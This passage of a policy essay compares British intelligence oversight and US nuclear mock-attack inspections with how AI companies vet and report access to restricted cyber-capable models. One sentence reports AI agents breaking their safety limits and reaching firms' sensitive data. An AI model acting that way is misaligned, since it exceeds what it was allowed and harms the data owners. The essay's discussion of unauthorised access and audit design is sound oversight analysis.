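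Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Prime Minister appoints the Commissioner for three years, on the joint recommendation of the UK's most senior judges and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. Only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove him early, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. The Act's *Oversight arrangements* part requires the people he inspects to give him any documents he asks for and access to their systems. He also reviews how GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, decides whether to disclose software flaws. A British judge can therefore inspect the files behind the same kind of decision that the US equities board makes.

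The power to demand documents mattered after an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023. Inspectors found that applications to authorise certain overseas activities cited documents the inspectors had not seen, and the department refused to show them. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal, arguing that the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit. Officials offered a summary of the conclusions instead. No authority had ever refused the Commissioner a document. He made a formal legal demand and asked the next Foreign Secretary to reconsider, and he received the documents in September 2024. A company could also offer its auditor a summary instead of the documents, and an auditor who relied only on a contract might have no power to demand them.

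Sometimes the authority doesn't have the records either. In 2023 the housing ministry reported that its contractors, while investigating unsafe cladding on buildings, had used informants without the required legal authorisation. The contractors had worked through intermediaries with a false cover story. The ministry had received only a sanitised summary, so IPCO had to get the fuller records from the contractors. If an AI company hires another firm to check applicants' identities, its auditor will need the right to see that firm's files too.

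The Commissioner's annual report also counts errors, most of which the authorities report themselves. These are the figures for the intelligence agencies.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 | 143 | 203 |
| Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) | 20 | 14 |
| GCHQ | 59 | 116 |
| Total | 222 | 333 |

The total rose by half. MI5's errors rose by 60 overall, but its errors with bulk personal datasets, which hold information about large numbers of people, rose by 70, from 43 to 113, so its other errors fell. MI5 had started stricter audits of the reasons staff record for examining these datasets, and most of the errors it found were typing mistakes. A reader with only the totals might have concluded that MI5 was becoming careless, but an overseer who had read the error reports could explain the increase.

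The Commissioner was less forgiving of the National Crime Agency, whose errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47. The agency found some of them by searching for old problems, but others happened because staff lacked training or ignored guidance. He raised the matter with the agency's head.

He found no "serious" errors in 2024 under any of the powers he oversees, but an error counts as serious only if it caused a person significant prejudice or harm and telling them would be in the public interest.

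### Who may cut the text

IPCO (2018) wrote its first annual report in two parts, a public one and a Confidential Annex with details of techniques and operations. The Commissioner sent both to the Prime Minister. For 2024, the Commissioner sent no separate confidential letter because he had been able to cover everything in the open report.

The Prime Minister must publish the report but may remove parts of it after consulting the Commissioner. *Oversight arrangements* also requires the Prime Minister to tell Parliament whether he has removed anything. Starmer (2025) told Parliament that the 2024 report contained nothing too sensitive to publish. Such a statement is valuable even when parts have been removed, because readers then know that something was withheld, even if they don't know what.

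The obvious weakness is that the Prime Minister leads the government whose agencies the report may criticise. The Prime Minister can remove material that would harm national security or prejudice the work of any authority the Commissioner oversees, and the second ground could cover a lot of embarrassing facts. Keir Starmer, who later held this power as Prime Minister, objected to the arrangement in 2016, when he was in opposition and the Act was still a bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Annual and other reports* (2016) records that he proposed sending the report straight to Parliament and letting the Commissioner decide what to remove. He withdrew the proposal after the minister promised to keep an open mind.

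Starmer also wanted the report to include the number of warrants that authorities requested, which would have let readers calculate the share that were granted.

The Commissioner submitted the 2024 report on 24 July 2025, and the government published it nearly five months later, on 16 December. Outsiders can't use a freedom of information request to get around the Prime Minister's decision, because a 2024 law exempted material from or relating to the Commissioner's office.

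### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends the confidential version of its security inspection report to legislators instead. NRC (2026) explained in a letter to a Senate committee that the law requires a yearly report in unclassified form and, if needed, a classified one. The public version is the *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

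The inspections include mock attacks. NRC inspectors study a plant's defences and rehearse possible attacks on a model of the site. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weak points, with help from serving members of the US special operations forces. In the exercise, a mock adversary team tries to reach enough safety equipment to cause a release of radiation. One group of guards fights them with simulated weapons while another continues to protect the plant from real attacks.

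| | Public figures for 2025 | What the public report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 162, with a breakdown by subject | The procedure for testing a plant's response to attack |
| Findings | 64, by severity and subject | The details of each finding |
| Mock attacks | 33: 30 effective defences, 1 marginal, 2 ineffective | The plants that did badly and how the attackers succeeded |
| Expected threat | A general description | The size, weapons and tactics of the attacking force |

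This is a sensible division. Congress and the public learn that about one exercise in 16 exposed an ineffective defence, so they can see that the tests aren't a formality, but an attacker doesn't learn where those defences are.

The totals don't show how the NRC decides how serious a failure is. The NRC graded every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 as a "Green" finding, meaning one of very low security significance. There may be a good reason why a plant can fail to carry out its plan for stopping an attack and still receive the mildest grade. The NRC could explain its grading in general terms without identifying a plant.

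Findings also fell by 48 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Inspections fell by only 10 per cent, largely because of a government shutdown, so findings per inspection dropped from about 0.68 to 0.40. Plants may have become more secure, or inspectors may have found less because they checked fewer items. In June 2025 the NRC told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant's performance gave them reason to check more, which probably reduces findings. Re-inspecting a few plants with the older, larger samples could separate the two explanations.

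### Tracing a number back to its files

To check a published figure such as the gatekeeper's 80 refusals, an auditor asks for the list of 80 cases, picks some at random and reads the files to see whether the gatekeeper refused each one that year. This catches invented and misfiled cases but not missing ones, which aren't on the list.

To find those, the auditor has to start from a record that the gatekeeper keeps for another purpose. For approvals, the auditor could use the list of live accounts on the company's servers. If 5 per cent of those accounts had no matching approval in the published total, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For incidents, the auditor could start from complaints by outsiders, such as the supplier whose server the retailer's model probed. MI5 found that one hidden camera was still accessible after its authorisation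 had lapsed. It then reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases, uncounted because nobody had looked for them, in which it had recorded for too long or been slow to cancel an authorisation.

Definitions need the same attention. In IPCO's table of GCHQ errors, interception errors fell from 71 in 2022 to 7 in 2023, partly because IPCO had moved errors in bulk collection to a new row, as a note under the table explains. Across all the rows affected by the change, errors fell only from 76 to 47, then rose to 84 in 2024. An auditor can test a definition by asking someone who hasn't seen the gatekeeper's labels to label 50 files, then counting how often their labels differ from the gatekeeper's.

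Sometimes an outsider can spot a discrepancy but can't resolve it. One table in the NRC's report gives 18 completed mock-attack inspections at power plants in 2025, and another gives 17. The larger number might include an inspection at a nuclear fuel facility, or the tables might count completion differently. An auditor with access to the inspection files could find out.

To review redactions, an auditor reads the full text beside the public one and asks what harm publishing each removed passage would do. Suppose a company removes 40 passages, 25 for security, 10 for commercial reasons and 5 for privacy, and the auditor thinks six of the security redactions only hide embarrassing facts. The company might have the final say, but it should have to publish those numbers, including the six disputes. California's SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted text, so an auditor there could compare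 the two versions.

Companies worry that auditors will leak what they read. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions from other industries, including supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened. The paper is about outsiders who test models, some of whom need access to a model's inner workings. An auditor of access decisions needs the application files and usage records but not the model, so there is less to steal.

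### Outside checks on AI companies

Most outside checks on AI companies concern whether a model is safe, not whether the company chose its users fairly and carefully. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it considers its models' risks acceptable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for redacting these reports and for having outsiders review them. When the company introduced the reports in February 2026, it said the reviewers would see them with few or no redactions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request a review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

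That is better than letting managers pick their own critics. Still, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports "largely rely on self-reporting". Reviewers might examine how the company vets cyber customers if its safety case depended on that vetting. But they could accept that vetting keeps criminals out without asking how many honest applicants it turned away.

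The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses layered disclosure. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a full report on the risks of each of their most capable models. They publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks, and they may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Evaluators often get days with a model instead of weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

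Illinois's audit law, SB 315, requires outside checking instead of leaving it to developers' goodwill. What an audit covers depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the developer's own published safety framework, the auditor can test only the promises it contains, such as "we verify every customer's identity," so a developer could narrow the audit by promising less.

The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. CNA reported that officials and the companies set dates on 3 December for carrying it out. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee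 of the board meet by then to review compliance. CNA's account gives no date for publishing what the auditor or the committee finds.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Does it reach access decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Outside reviewers | Only where the safety case relies on vetting |
| EU code of practice | AI Office and outside evaluators | Only where access limits serve as a safeguard |
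| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor | Depends on the standard the auditor applies |
| White House accord | An external auditor and a board committee | No, judging by the tasks announced in December |

None of these clearly assigns anyone to draw a sample of refused applications and decide them again. A company could add that job to an auditor's contract at little extra cost, since it will already have cleared the auditor to see confidential material.

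### Does reporting change conduct?

Even an accurate report may have no effect. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared 18 policies that made organisations publish particular facts, such as the nutritional content of food. They found that disclosure works only if people notice the information, understand it and make different choices because of it. The organisation then has to notice those choices and improve. Many policies failed because one of these steps was missing.

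The evidence is uncertain even for the best-known success. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and an early study by Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the data in 2019 and concluded that the result didn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across southern California, and nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same fall.

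The chain is even weaker for restricted capabilities. A diner can avoid a restaurant with a poor grade, but a hospital whose records are stolen with the help of a badly vetted user never chose the gatekeeper that approved that user. The readers most able to act are legislators, regulators, insurers and large customers, so a gatekeeper's report should answer the questions they would ask before changing a rule or signing a contract.

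Publishing scores can also make conduct worse. Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals shifted towards healthier patients and sicker patients fared worse. An AI company that publishes only its incidents is similarly tempted to refuse a small water utility with weak security, even though that utility may need the model most. Publishing refusals by type of applicant would make this pattern easier to see.

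The British Commissioner's experience suggests that an overseer has more effect when he controls something the authorities want. His staff approve requests for phone and internet records, and noticed that police and other bodies were marking too many as urgent. The share marked for a decision within six hours reached 25 per cent in April 2024. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the label, IPCO raised this with them, and by November the share had fallen to 18 per cent.

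He has had much less success with the ageing computer system that police use to manage intercepted material. The Home Office originally planned to replace it in 2020. After years of complaints from the Commissioner, it announced in July 2024 that it would not build a central replacement and that the police and other agencies would have to develop their own.

### Ritual and capture

Critics of transparency can point to that computer system as evidence that reports become a ritual, in which the overseer makes the same complaint each year and the department thanks it. IPCO's own review found that its reports were repetitive and that their length deterred readers, so it reorganised the 2024 edition by theme. That probably makes the report easier to read, but it also makes it harder to follow one agency from year to year. A better way to keep reports from becoming a ritual is to list every recommendation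 from the previous report and what happened to it. Readers would then notice a complaint in its fifth year, and a legislator would know which official to summon.

Capture is harder to detect. An overseer who works closely with an organisation for years may come to see problems as its managers do, and when the evidence is confidential nobody else can tell. The Commissioner has some reasons to be accommodating. The Prime Minister can reappoint him, and the Home Office, which he inspects, sets his budget. It gave him £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 per cent less than the year before. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* treats the small number of refused applications as a sign of careful preparation by the authorities and rigour by its judges, but lenient judges would also refuse few applications. But a captured overseer is unlikely to have fought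 the Foreign Secretary for documents and then told the public about it.

The case for capture is stronger at the NRC. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes the history in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). By 1998 the agency had tested 57 nuclear plants, and 27 of the plants had failed to stop the mock attackers despite strengthening their defences beforehand. The industry pressed the NRC to end the tests, and it did so that summer, but it restored them after staff leaked their objections to the press. In 2005, after the September 11 attacks, Congress required the NRC by law to run such tests.

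The commissioners have decided that the NRC will stop running the mock attacks when the current cycle ends in 2028. Its inspectors will instead observe one exercise that the plant runs itself, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency's staff had recommended two exercises, and Lyman adds that the staff had not offered the commissioners the option of only observing.

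A reasonable argument for the change is that a plant's own guards know its weak points and may test them more honestly if the purpose is to learn rather than to pass. The commissioners also told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines. But evidence of a decline would have to come partly from exercises that the plants run, and a plant can choose an easier attack to get a good result. If the NRC's report for 2029 shows no ineffective defences, that result won't be comparable with the two in 2025.

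No single rule prevents capture, but a few make it less likely. Someone other than the gatekeeper can choose and pay the auditor. A long, non-renewable term removes the auditor's incentive to please whoever would decide on reappointment. Employees also need a way to report that the published account is wrong. Anyone, including serving staff, can go to the British Commissioner with serious concerns about the authorities he oversees, and three people or groups did so in 2024. He found one set of allegations unsubstantiated, had too little information to investigate another, and still had the third open when he reported. NRC staff used an internal dissent procedure in 1998, but senior managers rejected their objections. The tests resumed only after newspapers reported the dispute, so a channel for dissent should lead to someone outside the organisation.

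## What AI companies publish about their restricted models

Anthropic and OpenAI explain in detail how applicants can get access to their most cyber-capable models, but publish very little about who is approved. Both started with limited programmes in early 2026 and had expanded them by autumn. Both have published some totals for approved organisations, but neither has published how many applicants it rejected.

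### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its successor

On 7 April Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided against a general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Anthropic chose the partners itself, though maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. It offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed.

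On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. This tells outsiders what kind of organisation Anthropic wanted. But Anthropic didn't publish how it made the estimate, so companies that were passed over couldn't check whether they had met the same test.

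Anthropic also took applications for a Cyber Verification Program, which at first covered only its less restricted models. On 6 October it added Mythos models to this programme and divided it into the three tiers that our imaginary retailer encountered. Glasswing members moved into the highest tier, Specialized Access, without having to seek approval again for current models. A new applicant for that tier has to show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank payment networks, and list the work it can't do in the middle tier. The Glasswing members entered under a different test. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid interrupting their work, but an outsider looking for favouritism would want to know how many came in this way.

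To pass the identity checks, an individual must show a physical passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. The lowest tier permits work such as malware analysis and incident response, the middle tier adds exploit development, and the highest covers tests of critical infrastructure. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells to clients.

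Anthropic's monitoring relies on keeping customers' data, which it does for 30 days by default with Mythos models. Some customers in the programme are exempt, and Anthropic retains none of their data. It presumably can't review those customers' past requests if it later suspects misuse, so knowing how many customers are exempt would help outsiders judge the monitoring. If an organisation in either of the upper tiers exceeds its user limit, Anthropic cuts off all of the organisation's workspaces until it is back within the limit. In other cases, Anthropic withdraws access at its discretion.

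Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model is the same as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but with different safeguards. Biologists can apply for access through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cyber work does not loosen the biology safeguards. The announcement gives no criteria or numbers for the biology programme.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

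OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company checks people as well as their requests because someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be a programmer fixing the code or a criminal planning to attack it. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity, and researchers who wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

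The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work, and individuals can apply for it. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which is for advanced testing. Using the most capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval on top of Red. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red "as an exception", but doesn't say how many or why.

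An organisation first fills in a form. A company called Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI carries out its own "eligibility and suitability checks" before deciding, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Reviewers could read the last factor as favouring a famous company over a small water utility, or the reverse. Anthropic's list of acceptable certificates and other evidence for its middle tier is easier to check, so a refused applicant with the right certificate at least knows that there was another reason.

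OpenAI's contract limits access to the customer's own staff and bars them from sharing it. Customers must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately, so OpenAI should have records from which it could publish a yearly total of these reports. It may also suspend customers without a refund "in its sole discretion". Separate terms for government work prohibit offensive operations. Neither company's programme rules promise a customer written reasons or a hearing before it loses access.

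### The public record at the start of December 2026

The table shows the position on 2 December. "Not found" means that the company's programme pages and announcements do not give the information.

| Governance fact | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision body | Partly published: the company decides, with the US government involved in the top tier; no office or panel named | Partly published: the company decides after Persona verifies the business; no office or panel named |
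| Standard | Published for evidence and security controls; partly published for discretionary factors | Partly published: four broad factors |
| Organisations admitted | Partly published: about 50 in April and 200 in June; no later total and no split by tier | Partly published: 2,000 "organizations and workspaces" on 3 September; no split by tier |
| Users admitted | Not found; limits of 75 and 25 per organisation in the upper tiers | Partly published: "thousands" |
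| Applications refused | Not found | Not found |
| Appeals | Not found | Not found |
| Unauthorised access or misuse by customers | Partly published: one investigation confirmed; no totals | Not found |
| Growth | Partly published: about fourfold from April to June | Partly published: from hundreds of teams in April to the September total |

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives the figure of 2,000. One organisation can have several workspaces, so the number of organisations may be well below 2,000. The growth figure is also rough because the units changed. In April, TestingCatalog, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The September announcement again gave "thousands" of defenders, which could mean either no growth or a fourfold rise from 2,000 to 8,000.

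A count of Red users would also miss some people with similar powers. Someone approved only for Blue can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, if their organisation has Red. The programme also reaches companies that never applied. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, such as IBM and Cloudflare, that can use the models to protect their clients. The clients don't get the model, but a count of approved organisations doesn't show how many systems the partners are testing with it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) similarly announced in August that Mythos 5 would soon be available in partners' security tools.

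Applicants now get less information than they did in the summer. In July Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* had an "Appeals" section, in which the company said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake and offered a form for contesting decisions. The current rules tell refused applicants that they can reapply after seven days. Reapplying helps an organisation that has found better evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the first decision was wrong. An organisation that succeeded on its fourth attempt would also add three refusals to any published total, so Anthropic would need to count organisations as well as applications.

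In October Anthropic also published five reasons why an organisation might not get access:

- its main business is not defence
- Anthropic can't verify what it is or does
- its legal environment makes it likely that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers
- it has applied for a tier whose requirements it doesn't meet

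The December version of the page doesn't include the list. Anthropic may still apply all five criteria, but a company refused because of the country it operates in would now have more trouble guessing why. Anthropic could safely restore the list because it contained no screening signals and so gave impostors little help.

Anthropic has been more open about what its models find. On 22 May, well before its 90-day deadline, it reported that it and its partners had discovered more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none had been repaired and that the company's refusal to release details was "a big problem". Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws. About five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck used it to calculate that only 202 of 26,153 claimed findings, or 0.8 per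 cent, had been fixed.

That percentage is harsh because its denominator includes findings that nobody had yet sent to the software's maintainers. Of the 2,298 findings that Anthropic had sent and had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates, maintainers had fixed about 9 per cent. Both sides of the dispute can at least see these numbers, but nobody can do the same calculation for access decisions because there is no ledger of them.

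### Unauthorised access to Mythos

On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Two days later Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access.

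Anthropic disclosed much less. It confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's computer systems. It also said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. VKTR, another technology news site, noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group had lost access, or whether it had used the model's offensive capabilities.

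| Fact | Disclosed by Anthropic | Reported by the press |
|---|---|---|
| Type of route | A supplier's systems | The same, with a contractor in the group |
| When it began | No | 7 April |
| Number of people | No | A handful |
| What they did | No | Regular use, but no cyberattacks |
| Whether it had ended | No | Not when Bloomberg reported it |

Anthropic had good reason to withhold the exact method while someone else could still use it. It could have published most of the other facts as soon as it had blocked that method. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, but only someone with the usage logs could confirm that the group had done nothing harmful. An outside auditor could have checked those logs and published the result in one line.

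The contractor's role matters most for the design of an access programme. If Bloomberg was right, the group got access through a contractor rather than as a customer, so stricter customer vetting would probably not have stopped it. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing six weeks later, it said new members would have to meet its security requirements. The announcement didn't mention the incident or explain what Anthropic required of its own suppliers. A report that counts only approved customers would omit everyone with access through work for the company or one of its contractors.

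California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report either, because, according to the published facts, nobody had stolen the model's weights or been injured. The public learned of the incident because someone talked to a journalist, and a reporting regime can't depend on that happening.

CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, disclosed that AI agents had broken their safety limits and gained access to Indian firms' sensitive data. According to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. In the April incident, by contrast, people had gained access to a model without permission. The companies should report the two kinds of incident separately, because better identity checks might reduce unauthorized access by people but do nothing to stop agents from breaking their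 limits.

### The commercial gatekeeper criticism

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. It argues that selective access suits the companies very well because they can sell dangerous capabilities while keeping them from criminals. If two security firms compete for a hospital's business and only one can use the best model, the model's owner has influenced which firm gets the contract.

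The original Glasswing list shows why outsiders might be suspicious of how Anthropic chose its partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They also maintain software that billions of people depend on, so a disinterested panel might well have chosen them too. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Its rivals could not tell whether Anthropic had considered any other bank, including for the places that went to unnamed organisations.

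Four Comcast employees developed the argument in a paper for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. They warn that opaque decisions can amount to "de facto market gatekeeping", because an excluded company can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. They add that no AI company knows all the equipment used in telephone networks, power stations and banks, so informal selection may leave whole sectors without help. They want public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, the order in which access expands, who coordinates access and what happens to those who misuse it.

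Comcast has an interest here, because the authors would give priority to organisations whose disruption would endanger security, the economy or the public, and a large internet provider would have a strong claim. The questions are still good ones. Anthropic's current rules explain eligibility in some detail, and both companies set out participants' duties. They say little about the order in which access will expand, beyond listing favoured sectors, and each company decides what the penalties are.

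OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that advanced capabilities "should reach defenders broadly" but that access should increase with trust and safeguards. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, with priority for water systems, electricity networks, local governments and other defenders with little money. It also says that buying its products does not guarantee access. Anthropic likewise expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber tools, and wants to release Mythos-level capabilities generally once it has strong enough safeguards.

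Wide access weakens the criticism. A place among 50 organisations is worth far more to a business than a place among 20,000, and a firm that one company refuses can apply to the other. This is less true of the top tiers, where places remain scarce and the capabilities are most valuable. Growth in access also doesn't show that a company judged any particular applicant fairly. OpenAI, for example, could approve 2,000 organisations and still refuse a qualified competitor of one of its partners.

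Selection by the companies also has a practical defence, since somebody has to choose while a model is too dangerous for general release, and in April no public body was ready to do it. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation bringing together companies and governments might be best placed to do this work in the medium term. Eight months later, Anthropic still makes the decisions, although the US government takes part in the most sensitive ones. A company that considers its role temporary could say what would have to happen before it handed the job over.

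Limits on access can exclude a whole country. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Glasswing at first had no Indian members. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian firms maintain code used around the world. Anthropic included India in the June expansion but did not name the recipients, and outsiders cannot tell whether the letter affected the decision.

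### Naming customers

Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it gave access to Mythos in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but some names became public anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. An Indian official revealed that CERT-In had access. In November, Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access, and its chief executive wrote that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers".

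Confidentiality may still be useful despite these leaks and announcements. Hostile intelligence services already targeted NATO, so naming it probably adds little risk. Naming a rural water company with only one security employee would be much riskier. Customers may also have their own reasons for silence. For example, a bank's clients may worry if they learn that it is testing an old payment system before it has repaired anything.

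OpenAI has named far more of its participants. Its April announcement lists 17 companies, eight of them banks or investment firms. Large companies can bear the extra attention and often want the publicity, so a list based on consent will favour them. Such a list could make a programme seem to serve only big business when most members were small. Totals by sector, size and country would correct this without naming anyone, provided the AI company merged categories with only one or two members. Data Ingenious withheld the details that would help a thief most, such as its tier and which employees have access. That seems a sensible model for voluntary announcements.

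Secrecy about government customers is harder to defend, at least for totals. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had engineers inside the US National Security Agency, helping it to use Mythos for offensive operations. Four months later Anthropic told applicants that it took a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military and intelligence customers. Both can be true, since the agency may have its own agreement and a cautious approach still allows some approvals. But outsiders can't tell whether the caution leads to refusals or only to longer reviews. OpenAI has said that its users include defence and law enforcement organisations, without saying how many. Both companies could publish the number of government customers and the number permitted to carry out offensive work, or else explain what an adversary would do differently if it knew these totals.

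### Four figures that would reveal favouritism or weak vetting

Outsiders could start looking for these failures without customers' names or files if companies published four more things.

1. For each tier, the number of applications received, approved, refused, withdrawn and still waiting, with a separate line for applicants that have a commercial tie to the company.
2. The number of organisations and individuals admitted outside the ordinary standard, including waivers, exceptions and transfers from an older programme.
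3. The results when an independent reviewer decides a random sample of cases again without knowing which applicants have commercial ties.
4. The number of cases of misuse and unauthorised access, with the number of people who can reach the model, including employees and contractors.

The company would have to define a commercial tie in advance. The definition could cover any applicant that invests in the company, resells its models or spends more than a stated amount with it.

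Suppose a company receives 200 applications for its middle tier from organisations with such ties and approves 180 (90 per cent). It receives 800 from everyone else and approves 480 (60 per cent). The gap may reflect favouritism, or it may arise because large customers are more likely to have certificates and experienced testers. The third figure helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the reviewer reassesses 100 approved applications from each group.

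| Approvals the reviewer would have refused: with ties | Without ties | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Applicants with ties were better qualified |
| 18 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Favouritism |
| 18 of 100 | 18 of 100 | Weak vetting of everyone |

The reviewer should also sample rejected applications, because a company can favour its partners by turning away their qualified rivals. If a tier has only 40 members, the reviewer can read every file. The company can then publish one combined result for the upper tiers each year.

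The second figure would show how many of Anthropic's top-tier members came from Glasswing and how many individuals have Daybreak Red as an exception. A large number could have an innocent explanation, but the company would have to give it. The fourth figure would have included the group that gained access to Mythos in April, although none of its members were customers.

Only the third of the four might encourage an attacker. A criminal who reads that 18 of every 100 approved applications should have been refused may decide that a forged application is worth trying. The company could have three months to recheck its approvals and tighten its vetting before it publishes that number. It should then publish the original result along with the number of customers it removed.

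## The unpublished US framework for frontier AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules for admitting customers to their most dangerous models, but few of the results. The US government now reviews the same models and publishes neither its rules nor its results. The reviews are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. His administration had revoked the previous government's AI order on its first day and had resisted proposals that might slow the industry. Mondaq, a legal news site, attributes the change in policy to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

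### From executive order to framework

The order told federal agencies to create:

- a classified benchmarking process, run by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to measure models' cyber skill and set the level at which one becomes a "covered frontier model"
- a voluntary framework under which developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to it, and let selected "trusted partners" use it before general release
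- a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws

The order doesn't define a covered frontier model. According to De Mooy, the NSA director decides which models qualify. The NSA has its own interest in these models because it breaks into foreign computers. With a month of exclusive access to a model that finds software flaws, the agency could collect some before the software's makers could fix them. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it forbids this or requires such flaws to go to the equities board.

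Ten days after the order, the export licensing office BIS gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for the framework, and its *Complaint* (2026) says the government had never before used this export-control power on an AI model. Officials restored Mythos 5 only for unnamed trusted partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In late June OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to limit its newest models to partners that officials had vetted. De Mooy describes a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6. So officials were already deciding who could use new models more than a month before the framework was ready.

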